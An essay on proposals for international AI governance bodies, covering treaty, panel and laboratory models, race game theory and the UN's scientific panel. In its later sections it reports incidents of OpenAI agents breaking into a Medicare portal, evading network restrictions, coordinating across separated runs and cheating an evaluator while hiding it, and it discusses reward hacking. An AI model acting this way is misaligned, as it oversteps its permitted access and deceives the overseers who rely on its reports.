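# International institutions for governing advanced AI, and the dispute over near-term and long-term risks

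## What is proposed and what is disputed

International AI governance is the effort to get states to agree on common rules, knowledge or projects for artificial intelligence. Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and heads of government have proposed new international bodies for the most capable systems. Some of these bodies would only assess the evidence on risks and benefits. Others would set safety standards, check that states and companies follow them, run a shared laboratory, or hold back development altogether. From the start, some researchers who study fairness and accountability in AI have objected that the bodies would guard against feared catastrophes and neglect the discrimination and abuse that AI systems already cause.

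### Advanced AI and the harms in question

Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and their successors. "General-purpose" means that one system can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and producing images, whereas a narrower system might only match faces or score loan applications. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines frontier AI in nearly the same way, as "highly capable general-purpose AI models". Neither definition sets a level of ability, so which systems count as advanced changes from year to year.

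Governments' recent actions reflect how capable these systems have become. In September 2026, 22 political leaders endorsed a statement titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the signatories, who were writing to persuade, cited what they said were recent cases of AI systems getting round testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and entering real-world computer systems without permission. Earlier in the year, the United States government used export controls to take the most capable model of the American company Anthropic offline for everyone, then let roughly a hundred American institutions have it two weeks later, according to Accascina's *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (2026).

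Present harms are those that deployed AI systems already cause, including discrimination, wrongful identification, fraud and abusive imagery. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm from AI, up to human extinction. Such harm could come from misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, or from loss of control, in which AI systems act against human direction and people cannot stop or correct them. Misuse falls into both categories, since it includes fake sexual images, which people already make, and weapons that nobody has yet built with AI's help. Many writers instead use the terms "near-term" and "long-term" risks, but they do not all mean the same thing by them.

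### Kinds of institution, and the precedents

An international institution is a standing body or agreement through which several states set rules, share knowledge or act together. These institutions can have very different powers, and people debating AI governance usually explain each kind by pointing to an existing organisation in another field.

A treaty body gets its authority from an agreement that states have signed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not use civilian nuclear technology for military purposes. The IAEA's *The "Atoms for Peace" Agency* describes the promotional work, and the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Work* traces the checks to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that grew out of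 a 1944 convention, helps states agree on technical standards for civil aviation, which they then write into their own rules. ICAO does not regulate airlines, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* page treats the interpretation and implementation of its standards as each state's sovereign responsibility. Both bodies are based on treaties, but the IAEA has staff inside the plants it monitors, while ICAO works through national regulators. Proposals for AI differ considerably over which of these models to follow.

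An expert panel informs governments but makes no rules. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, assesses published research on climate change so that governments have a common account to work from. For a recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on some 14,000 papers. The United Nations now has a panel for AI too, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which released its first global assessment in Geneva in July 2026.

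States can also form a club, a smaller group that agrees on rules for its members and may admit others later. The Group of Seven, for example, has held discussions on AI called the Hiroshima Process. Or states can fund a joint laboratory like CERN, an intergovernmental centre where scientists from many countries do particle physics together. Uppsala University (2026) describes a similar plan for mid-sized economies, which would pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models, so that they need not depend on whichever states control the leading ones.

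People who call for "a global body for AI" can want very different things, and they choose different precedents accordingly. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* notes that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, proposed an entity akin to CERN, which produces research. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, favoured something like the IAEA, which carries out inspections.

None of the precedents fits well enough to copy. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) argues that no existing model can be "copy-pasted" onto the risks of frontier AI, partly because safety expertise and computing resources sit in a few private companies, most of them American. The precedents show only that states have managed each of these jobs at least once, for some other technology or science.

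### The paper of July 2023

The common reference point for the proposals is a white paper that Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) published under the title *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. It starts from eight functions that someone might have to perform internationally, from safety research to control over inputs such as chips, and groups them into four model institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, much as the IPCC does for climate.
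- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards for advanced systems, help states to put them into practice and possibly monitor compliance, with ICAO and the IAEA among its precedents.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that develops or acquires cutting-edge AI and spreads access to it, especially to societies that the market serves badly.
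- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and access to models that they need to make AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse, on the pattern of CERN.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, also uses four categories, but it sorts by function. Its categories include shared scientific knowledge, common norms and broad access to benefits. Ho and colleagues' four models do not include treaties that would cap or stop the development of advanced AI, though the paper does discuss monitoring large training runs and controlling their inputs.

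Eleven people wrote the paper, and their employers matter to the later argument. Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe worked at Google DeepMind, which led the project and is one of the companies developing frontier AI. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield held a post at the University of Toronto and did contract work for OpenAI. The other six came from universities and research institutes: Yoshua Bengio from Montréal, Robert Trager and Duncan Snidal from Oxford, Allison Carnegie from Columbia, Margaret Levi from Stanford and Rumman Chowdhury from Harvard. Five of the eleven thus worked for companies that a Governance Organization would have to oversee, directly or through national regulators. That is a fair reason to look closely at which risks they thought such a body should attend to, though it does not make their reasoning wrong.

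Ho and colleagues list obstacles to each of their institutional models and do not claim that theirs is the most promising way to group the functions. The Commission might fail to reach consensus because there is little research on advanced AI to assess and because states would press their interests. The Governance Organization might set standards too slowly. The Collaborative might spread dangerous technology along with the useful kind, and the Safety Project might never get proper access to companies' AI models. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, Ho (2023) warned that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology, although the comparisons are useful at the start.

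### Calls from governments in 2026

The September 2026 statement, which Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched, calls on companies for mandatory testing before they deploy a model and for independent evaluation. It also calls on UN member states to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification (checking, by inspection or technical means, that a party keeps an agreement) and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. This institution broadly resembles the Governance Organization proposed in 2023. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore signed the statement. The Hindustan Times did not find the United States, China, Britain or France among the signatories, and noted that the statement is not binding and does not define the thresholds.

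On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Many of the governments present also saw being left out of AI as a danger, and participants asked for shared regional pools of the processors on which AI runs, so that every country has a basic level of computing power.

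Accascina complains that practice lags far behind these calls. He argues that the UN works on the use of AI, through ethical recommendations and development goals, but has no meaningful presence where companies produce frontier systems. No multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies, but the multilateral system offers other states nothing comparable. Accascina's article is an opinion piece and gives the new scientific panel little credit, but the panel does write assessments rather than test models.

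### The objection

Bodies of this kind focus on future catastrophes, some of which may never happen, while biased and misused AI systems are already harming people. An institution designed around the most powerful models would devote its attention, money and authority to those catastrophes and leave the people being harmed now no better protected.

Chatham House published *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* in June 2023, a month before Ho and colleagues' paper. It found no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI and held that hypothetical concerns were drawing public attention away from pressing legal and ethical ones. Anyone who repeats the claim about evidence now has to account for the incidents that the leaders cited in 2026, even if a break-in by an AI system is a long way from extinction. Whether hypothetical concerns draw attention away from present ones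 is a separate, empirical question. The present harms are not in much doubt. Creatives Unite's *Why the world needs the UN to keep an eye on AI* gives as examples predictive policing models that disproportionately target certain communities and automated welfare systems that shut out vulnerable people.

That article, however, argues that such harms are a reason for the UN to act. Several people one might expect to oppose a global body have also cited them in calling for one. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the 2023 paper with ten others, made her name in work on algorithmic fairness. At the consultancy Accenture she led the design of a tool to find and reduce bias in AI systems (Stanford HAI, *Rumman Chowdhury*), and at Twitter she directed a team that looked for harms caused by the platform's algorithms. In April 2023, three months before the paper came out, she called for a global governance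 body for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like). According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI desperately needs global oversight* (2023), her reason was that the social, economic and political disruptions exceed what any one government, company or civil society group can solve. The same month, *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, by Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel, cited "bias, misinformation or worse" as grounds for such an agency. The think tank CIRSD lists Chowdhury and Marcus together with Altman as advocates of an organisation like the IAEA.

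The two sides therefore overlap, since both include people who want international institutions. They disagree about the mandate. Ho and colleagues count biased outcomes among the challenges of powerful AI, but they say governments and companies must settle bias and privacy domestically. They want their Governance Organization to focus primarily on advanced systems that pose significant global risks, because billions of people already use AI every day and a body needs a narrower scope to work efficiently. The critics have therefore read the proposal's scope correctly. Whether the omission is a fault depends on who else would deal with what the body leaves out, and on how seriously one should take the catastrophes it is meant to prevent.

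What could each kind of body achieve, given what states and companies would let it do? Should it protect the people AI systems harm today, everyone who might suffer in a catastrophe, or both?

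## Why national rules might not be enough

The case for acting internationally has four steps. First, some harms from advanced AI cross borders, so a state cannot keep them out with its own rules. Second, the states that could stop those harms at the source hesitate, because rivals may undercut a state that regulates alone. Third, existing international bodies do not adequately address these problems. Fourth, somebody therefore needs to do international work that nobody does now. Someone who accepts the first three steps might still want a smaller remedy than a new organisation.

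### Harm that starts in another country

In 2023, Ho and colleagues had to argue largely from possible harms. They pointed out that AI systems could already reinvent dangerous chemicals, and that people might use them to build cyberweapons that threaten critical infrastructure. People can use AI products from other countries, and the effects of accidents and misuse can cross borders. They concluded that national regulation might fail to manage the risks even inside the state that adopts it.

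Since then there have been real incidents. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion that it attributed to an autonomous system of AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. A few days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) says that OpenAI had been testing the models' cyber capabilities internally, with some of their usual refusals reduced. This is the best-known incident of the year, but it is weak evidence for the first step. Hugging Face is a US firm (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, The Straits Times, 2026), as is OpenAI, so American law could in principle have dealt with all of it.

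The Australian incident crossed a border. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine for an internal test got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

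OpenAI reported its Medicare breach to the responsible agency twelve weeks after it happened, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company did not email the agency until 10 September, and it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office found out nine days later. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have stayed undiscovered without that email. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents acted in unintended ways, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

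Even if all this is true, it may be a poor argument for a world body. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Australian law already forbids breaking into computers, and a task force is considering whether anyone broke that law (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). In *Out of Bounds*, written for the American think tank CSIS, Mehta (2026) traces the Hugging Face incident to flaws in the companies' cybersecurity and in the regulatory structures that oversee AI, and asks what the US government should do about them. If he is right, better American rules would have protected Australians too, without a treaty.

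The small amount of damage offers little reassurance, since it depended on what the portal happened to hold. Australia could not see or stop the test, and could apply its law only after a foreign company chose to disclose what had happened. Australia is considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The duty would bind companies that want to do business in Australia, but would probably have little effect on others. The point about American rules is harder to answer, because the United States could prevent much of this harm by itself. The argument that national rules might not be enough therefore depends on whether the United States has reasons not to do so.

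### The fear of falling behind

As of October 2026, no federal law or regulation specifically required American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. In a Project Syndicate article, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin add that bills to create such a duty have stalled in Congress. The main federal body that tests AI models has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's institute. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one.

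Ho and colleagues had expected such hesitation. They argued that the geopolitical gains from AI are large, so states may regulate less than they should, and that opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness. When prominent researchers called in October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all economically valuable intellectual work), the American Enterprise Institute replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quote that reply as typical in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* If enough states reason this way, the result is a race to the bottom, in which states or firms weaken safeguards because their rivals do.

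Smaller states that write their own strict rules may also lose access to powerful AI systems. Ho and colleagues note that developers may be unwilling to export such systems to countries whose rules are unsuitable or inconsistent with those of other countries.

China, the rival that Americans usually have in mind, regulates AI quite heavily, which complicates this part of the argument. Lee and Hedlin describe recent Chinese requirements for safety testing, traceable models and safeguards against loss of control. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) denied that there was a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches the most competent people in every cognitive field. They observed that governments were putting relatively little money into frontier systems, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and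 that developers were giving away many of their models. The American government might therefore lose less by regulating than it fears, and the bills may have stalled more because of politics in Washington than because of anything China does.

Even a mistaken belief in a race can have the same effect as a real one, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves warn that talk of a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Outsiders also can't easily judge how strict the Chinese rules are in practice, since Lee and Hedlin report that several agencies share the oversight and none of them specialises in AI safety. I would therefore not put much weight on the word "race". There is evidence of pressure against regulating alone, but nobody has measured how strong it is.

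### Eight functions, and who performs them

Ho and colleagues divided their eight functions into four that concern research and the spread of technology and four that concern rules and their enforcement. They also noted who was already performing each function in 2023.

| Function | What it involves | Who performed it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| *Research and diffusion* | | |
| Conduct or support safety research | Finding ways to reduce misuse and accidents | Nobody yet; Britain and the United States had plans |
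| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Reaching a shared understanding of what AI may do | OECD, Global Partnership on AI, G7, ITU |
| Develop frontier AI | Building the most capable systems | Nobody |
| Distribute and enable access | Providing systems, training and infrastructure | Nobody |
| *Rules and enforcement* | | |
| Set safety norms and standards | Writing guidelines for development and use | ISO and IEC, at an early stage |
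| Support implementation | Helping states and firms apply the standards | Almost nobody |
| Monitor compliance | Audits, evaluations, certificates or licences | Almost nobody |
| Control inputs | Managing or monitoring models, chips and data | American, Japanese and Dutch export controls |

So work was under way on three of the eight. The OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and the ITU (the UN's telecommunications agency) were among those building consensus, and the standards bodies ISO and IEC had begun work on norms. The export controls are an odd entry because they restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, which makes them at least as much a tool of rivalry as a form of shared governance.

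Most changes since 2023 concern consensus. The UN now has its scientific panel, which published an account of the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026. The same month, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which convened the meeting, argued that the matter falls within the Council's remit because AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain. In that year's General Assembly debate, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

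Two days later his government agreed with China to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements, which match closely, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that by 12 November the two governments were still developing the channel and planned to exchange practices for testing advanced models. These measures do not include monitoring or certification.

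*Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, suggests that existing UN bodies might grow into those jobs, but it also gives a good reason for doubt. A UN expert group on information security first met in 2004 and had produced 11 norms of responsible state behaviour by 2015. Two decades after that first meeting, the norms are still voluntary and attacks on critical infrastructure continue. The article therefore proposes making a few duties binding from the start, including independent tests before release for models above a compute threshold (a set amount of computation used in training) and prompt reports of serious incidents to a shared international registry.

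Lee and Hedlin point out that two governments cannot share information about incidents until each can get it from its own companies, and at present neither can count on that. This is a strong argument for passing national laws before the international work, or at least at the same time. The international work is still needed, because two national reporting laws that define an incident differently would produce reports that nobody can compare. Ho and colleagues leave open whether new or existing organisations should take on the missing functions, so their argument supports creating a new organisation only if existing ones cannot perform them.

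### Two small games

The reason states would race determines which of the missing functions matters most. Two games with invented payoffs illustrate this. In each, two states choose between being careful and racing. The table gives one state's payoffs, and its rival faces the same ones.

| The state's choice | Game (a): rival careful | Game (a): rival races | Game (b): rival careful | Game (b): rival races |
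|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Races | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Game (a) is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival is careful, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. Racing is better in both cases (game theorists call it dominant), so both states race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful.

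A penalty can make care the better choice, but a promise cannot, since a state that fully trusts its rival still gains 1 by racing. If an inspector catches a racing state with probability *p* and the state then loses *F*, the expected payoff from racing is 4 − *pF* against a careful rival and 2 − *pF* against a racing one. Care is better in both cases once *p* × *F* exceeds 1. With a one-in-five chance of detection, *F* has to be above 5, which is more than a lone racer's entire payoff. If inspectors catch four racers in five, *F* only has to be above 1.25. Better detection therefore allows milder penalties, while states may never agree to the penalties needed when detection is poor.

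The calculation also assumes that somebody can still impose the penalty afterwards. A state that had won a decisive military advantage from AI might ignore the penalty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would therefore have to be very strong, but they find few concrete proposals beyond economic sanctions.

In game (b), a state's payoff from racing alone is lower than from shared restraint, perhaps because it fears losing control of what it builds. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each state wants to do whatever its rival does. If a state believes its rival will be careful with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, from being careful and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, from racing. Being careful is the better choice when *q* is above one half. Neither state has a reason to switch if both are careful or if both are racing,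 so mutual suspicion is enough to keep them racing.

Evidence can lower how much trust a state needs. If new findings persuaded both states that racing alone was worth only 2, care would be the better choice once *q* passed one third. Inspections would also help, by giving each state reason to assign a higher *q*.

Game (a) therefore calls for an enforcer, and game (b) for shared evidence and trust. An enforcer is the more general remedy. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, and this holds here, since a penalty with *pF* above 1 makes care the better choice in game (b) as well. A scientific panel cannot solve game (a) unless its findings change how valuable the states think racing is. A designer who did not know which game the states were playing would want an enforcer, if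 the leading states would accept one.

### Who thinks it is which game

According to Roussel and colleagues, the prevailing view is that racing is each state's dominant strategy, as in game (a). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that view, which they reconstruct from the statements of those who have urged the United States to race. They cite the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and the US government's AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title. They also cite Altman and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, for saying that democracies should get to AGI first. Both men have since shifted their positions. In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing the development of capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and Altman supported him.

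In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which both states do best if both hold back. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals would have cause to attack before it was finished, a loss of control would be catastrophic for the state that built it, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman assign each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. They concede that other estimates could favor racing. For example, the United States would go ahead if it saw a 10% risk of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China would otherwise build one with equally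 bad results.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion in steps. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, lower the payoff of mutual racing because of the risks, and then lower the payoff of racing alone because a lead may not bring domination. Mutual restraint and lone racing are then both worth 3, mutual racing is worth 1, and a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0. They say that racing is no longer dominant. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it never does worse than restraint, and any chance that the rival will race makes it the better choice. Their case therefore depends on their further claims that one state's restraint makes the other's more likely and that cooperation brings benefits of its own.

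Other models suggest that the dispute is partly about quantities. Roussel and colleagues let two states either pause or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. They vary the harm a catastrophe would do, the winner's advantage, the gap between the states and the uncertainty about the technology. Both states race when the harm seems small relative to the winner's advantage and neither state is far ahead. When the harm seems large enough, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these extremes, some cases work like game (b), and in others the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. They think the range of conditions under which both would pause is still limited but growing. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a ban.

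Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find much the same pattern for two profit-seeking firms, and think it might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities exceed a slowly rising level of safety, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. When the hazard is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, the only stable outcome is pacing, in which the leader stops and waits for safety to catch up. In the middle range both are stable, and the outcome depends on the firms' expectations. An expert panel could therefore push states towards restraint if it found the danger greater than they had thought, or towards racing if its findings were reassuring.

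A symmetrical game cannot fully capture the position of a state that is behind in an AI race, which deserves more attention. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the unsafe choice earns more points in every round, whatever the other player does, but the risk of losing everything builds up. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Always being unsafe is therefore worse for both only when the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. In the experiment, falling behind made players less safe. An international regime that asked a trailing state to accept permanent second place would be working against that tendency.

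Both games may also be going on at once, over different issues. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. The American and Chinese governments have roughly followed this pattern, agreeing on an incident channel but committing to no limit on what their companies build.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder in both games. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm that abandons restraint gains a larger lead before its rival can respond. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was running on an unreleased model, in an internal test that Australia did not know about. Rules that let outsiders see such tests would make detection more likely in game (a) and give states better reason to trust each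 other in game (b).

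## Panels that assess the evidence

The least intrusive of the proposed bodies is a panel of experts who report what researchers know about AI, where they disagree and what nobody has studied yet. The panel makes no rules and has no power over companies, so states give up little by taking part. It could help most in the trust dilemma described above, where better evidence may be enough to make restraint worthwhile. Most people who propose such a panel for AI model it on the IPCC, with changes.

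### How the IPCC works

The IPCC's scientists do no new research for their assessments, which follow a fixed sequence:

1. Member governments decide which reports they want and approve an outline of each.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the IPCC's elected bureau chooses the authors.
3. The authors write a first draft, which other experts review, and then a second, which both experts and governments review.
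4. The authors draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates go through it with them line by line, and everyone has to agree on the wording.

Delegates can argue over any sentence in the summary, but Ho and colleagues note that each amendment has to be consistent with the underlying scientific report. A government that has approved a sentence can't easily disown it.

The procedure is slow and gives governments a chance to apply pressure. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a full cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, consider line-by-line approval of the summary the most serious threat to the IPCC's independence, ahead of its funding.

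### Three designs for AI

The Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues proposed follows this model most closely. It would assess benefits as well as risks, including how AI could help poorer countries develop, how regulation affects innovation, and which capabilities people could use to cause harm. Ho and colleagues want broad geographic representation in the decision-making bodies and mostly scientists in the working groups. They suggest line-by-line approval if legitimacy matters most.

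Ho and colleagues also see why the IPCC model might not work for AI. The IPCC has a mature science to summarise, which helps protect its authors from government pressure. The Commission would have to stimulate research on the risks of advanced AI, by holding workshops and publishing research agendas, before it had much to summarise. Its authors might first have to agree on a common vocabulary, as the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, did. Ho and colleagues think their proposal's aim is worthwhile in most circumstances, but that less formal advisory panels might keep up with the field better.

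Three months later, a group that included two heads of AI companies proposed a narrower panel in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). Like the IPCC, it would have international members and no regulatory power, but governments would have no part in approving the text of its reports. The panel would evaluate what AI systems can do, estimate when they will reach technical milestones, and develop benchmarks (standard tests of ability) where none exist. It would cover only safety and security, leaving other questions to "different fora". It would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing detailed information.

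The narrow focus is reasonable because a small group of specialists can work faster than a panel that covers everything from labour markets to languages. But the proposal would have settled the dispute over priorities before the panel met. It would have left discrimination to others without saying who. Suleyman and Amodei were running AI companies, and Eric Schmidt, another of the seven authors, had been chief executive of Google.

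The first design that governments put into practice was the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the Commission proposal, chairs it. Governments nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but the writers decide what goes in, and no delegates approve the summary. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the latest in February 2026. The report covers only general-purpose AI, so its scope is narrower than the Commission's, though it covers more than the safety panel's remit suggests, including effects on jobs.

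### The UN's panel

The United Nations General Assembly created a panel with a much wider remit, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. Minkara writes on the website of the UN's information centre in Washington that its 40 members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and China and Russia voted in favour.

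Each year, the members write a report synthesising existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and present it at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They can also publish thematic briefs between reports. They follow the IPCC's rule that findings should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The resolution confines them to non-military matters, so their first report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

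| Body | Subject | Who chooses the experts | Governments' say over the text | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Climate change | Its bureau, after nominations | Approve the summary line by line | Six to seven years |
| Commission on Frontier AI (proposed) | Opportunities and risks of advanced AI | Left open | Left open; line-by-line approval possible | Left open |
| International Panel on AI Safety (proposed) | Safety and security | Left open | None | "Regularly" |
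| International AI Safety Report | Risks of general-purpose AI | The chair and his team, with advisers whom states nominate | Advisers' comments only | Roughly yearly |
| UN panel | Opportunities, risks and impacts, except military | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's shortlist | None | Yearly, with briefs in between |

Countries disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the panel. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recounts that the bloc wanted governments to have some link to the panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators couldn't agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write the procedures. At the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of all member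 states sets the rules.

In July 2026 Tucker and colleagues complained that it was unclear whether governments could filter the findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel states in its Preliminary Report (2026) that it had full discretion over the content, and each member has promised to take no instructions from any government, which answers part of the complaint. But the panel doesn't explain in the report how its members settled their disagreements. It presents a "broad consensus" and adds only that no member need endorse every point.

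Influence from companies is harder to rule out. Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main job is at a large American technology company. The panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund), but Tucker and colleagues found no amounts, conditions or declarations of members' interests. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. The World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests before meetings, and the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews confidential declarations, so the UN panel would only match existing practice by doing something similar. Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism is harder to dismiss as hostility to the idea.

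### The first report and the first brief

The panel first met in March 2026 and wrote its Preliminary Report in three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. It announced the report on 1 July and planned its first comprehensive report for 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

Much of the Preliminary Report concerns unequal access to AI. According to the panel, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China. The panel counts 118 countries, most of them poorer, that take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. It also warns that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

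A list of evidence gaps near the end may be the most useful part for governments. Researchers can't yet tell whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy. AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use biological agents, but the panel finds the extent of that danger poorly understood. Researchers also know little about whether existing governance instruments work. The panel found more than 40 types, and few include a measure of their effect in the world.

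On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the brief, between May and July agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, all without a human directing the individual steps.

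The panel treats this as a case of misalignment, in which a capable system coordinates its actions towards a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's reasoning that systems which make mistakes out of ignorance usually get safer as they improve, while misaligned ones can get more dangerous because better planning helps them pursue the wrong goal. Training can produce such goals through reward hacking, where a system learns to score well without doing the task properly, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the scoring itself.

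Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, named three conditions under which people could lose control of an AI system: its goal is misaligned, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and nothing around it prevents it from doing so. He argued in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three had occurred together in a real system. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations. It reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and layered safeguards, as options for governments.

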